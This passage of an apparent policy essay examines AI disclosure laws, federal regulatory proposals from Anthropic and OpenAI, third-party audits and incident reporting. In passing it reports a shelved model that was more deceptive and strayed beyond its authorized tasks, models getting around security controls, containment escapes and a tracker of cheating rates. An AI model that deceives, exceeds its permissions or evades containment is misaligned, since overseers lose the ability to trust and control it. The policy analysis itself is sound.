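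Investors could also put pressure on the labs. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and in August Reuters described OpenAI as heading for a listing too. Regulators could require both to report serious containment failures to shareholders, as American mining companies must report their safety records.

### When a lab stopped its own model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

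Disclosure laws are meant to encourage this kind of decision. A company ran a test, disliked the result and gave up a release that would have earned money. In August, it had also paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it could add stronger security controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

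SB 53 may have helped, since it makes OpenAI follow its published framework, but nothing in the reporting credits the law. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, faced questions from several states and was preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have made the company more cautious, as could its staff's sincere concern about the model.

An internal decision can stop a release within a day, and the people who make it know far more than a regulator does. But the decision lasts only as long as the company's leaders support it, as the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. Disclosure can't replace these decisions, but it can make them more awkward to reverse. If a lab must publish the standard a model failed and, later, the results of the model it releases instead, outsiders can check whether the lab improved the model or lowered the standard.

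GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate Gray Swan found when it launched its tracker. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay contributed, because they never had access to the shelved model for comparison.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want Congress to do

Both companies asked for federal rules in June 2026, and they disagreed most about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

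OpenAI's blueprint would turn the state laws into a national one that overrides them. It would require federal testing before release, yearly independent audits, and published frameworks and reports. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line reading of the blueprint, finds that the testers could not block a model. If they ran out of time, the company could release it anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on the testing agency's staffing.

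Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency", and the company proposed a system closer to aviation safety regulation. According to Quartz, it would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. They would have to test their models, publish summaries and have at least one independent evaluator review the findings. The government could block or delay dangerous releases, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. State laws would stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

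By September OpenAI had moved somewhat closer to this. It asked Congress to require alignment checks before a model's release and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. The notice requirement would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web also lists a promise by the company to slow or stop development where the risks are unacceptable, though OpenAI did not make that promise to any particular party.

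Khan's most useful warning is that Congress could override state laws immediately and spend years building the replacement, leaving companies with almost no rules in between. The replacement could take that long because there is no agreed way to measure several of the risks the blueprint covers, such as loss of control, and the country has few qualified auditors. Anthropic's condition on state laws would reduce the risk of such a gap if Congress judged its own law by what was already working.

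### Would the rules only codify what large labs already do?

The Next Web argues that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's September list, so the rules would cost OpenAI little, while smaller rivals would have to build new departments to comply. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it a year later, when the company already had many of the needed processes in place. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could create a "moat" around established firms, though he accepted that they might also be needed.

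The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) likewise acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. Requiring a framework from a company that already has one adds little in the first year.

Mandatory disclosure may achieve more later. Companies have weakened voluntary promises before, and transparency scores fell while disclosure was voluntary. A legal duty also applies to the least open companies, some of which are far behind, with scores in the transparency index ranging from 14 to 95. India's spending rule likewise had the most effect on companies that had been spending little.

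Small companies have less to worry about than it may seem, because the main duties in California and New York start at $500 million in revenue. A firm approaching that threshold faces a jump in costs, which lawmakers could soften by phasing the duties in. The bigger risk is that incumbents who help shape the rules will ask for requirements they find easy to meet. OpenAI's proposal for written notice of security failures is encouraging because it would expose the company to more embarrassment.

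### Who should check the labs?

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its companies must hire outside auditors from January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). But the auditors will check each company against the company's own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint takes the same approach.

Such audits would be useful for catching a lab that promised a safeguard and never built it, but they would miss a lab that promised too little. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor paid by OpenAI would have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence meant. India's CSR impact assessments have the same weakness, because the company being assessed pays the assessor.

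Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. California is building that private industry instead. In September Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for outside verification bodies and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. His administration's November recommendations would make outside testing mandatory and let the state set minimum standards and order an emergency shutdown.

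Audits also depend on what the auditors can see and publish. Khan notes that under OpenAI's plan each lab would decide what to black out, and the auditors would not review those decisions. A regulator that received the full version in confidence could check whether the blacked-out parts were really trade secrets.

### Are the records useful?

Defenders of disclosure accept that it does little on its own and see it as preparation for other rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, argues that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Collecting evidence now would help lawmakers choose better rules later.

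Records can also matter in court. A company that publishes a framework gives an attorney general something to compare with its conduct, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework. Whistleblowers can point to a specific broken promise, which is easier to prove than general carelessness. After the July breach, Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

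Voluntary disclosure gave outsiders much less information. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI's answers to a congressman's questions were "insufficient" and left out the logs he had asked for. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A mandatory rule would remove that disadvantage.

However, the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage companies from keeping good records. If a lab has to report its risk assessments but does not have to carry them out thoroughly, it can protect itself by assessing less. India's draft rule on impact assessments has this flaw, since companies would have to publish any studies they commission but would no longer have to commission them. A law can fix this by specifying what companies must assess as well as what they must report.

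Lawmakers began to replace California's approach less than a year after it took effect. The November recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Around the start of December, the state's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). But to justify its recommendations, the governor's office mainly cited the escapes and break-ins, which the public learned about from the companies involved, not anything filed under SB 53.

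From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incident reports it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the first summary lists few incidents or none, readers won't be able to tell whether the labs had a safe year or the definition of an incident was too narrow to cover what went wrong.
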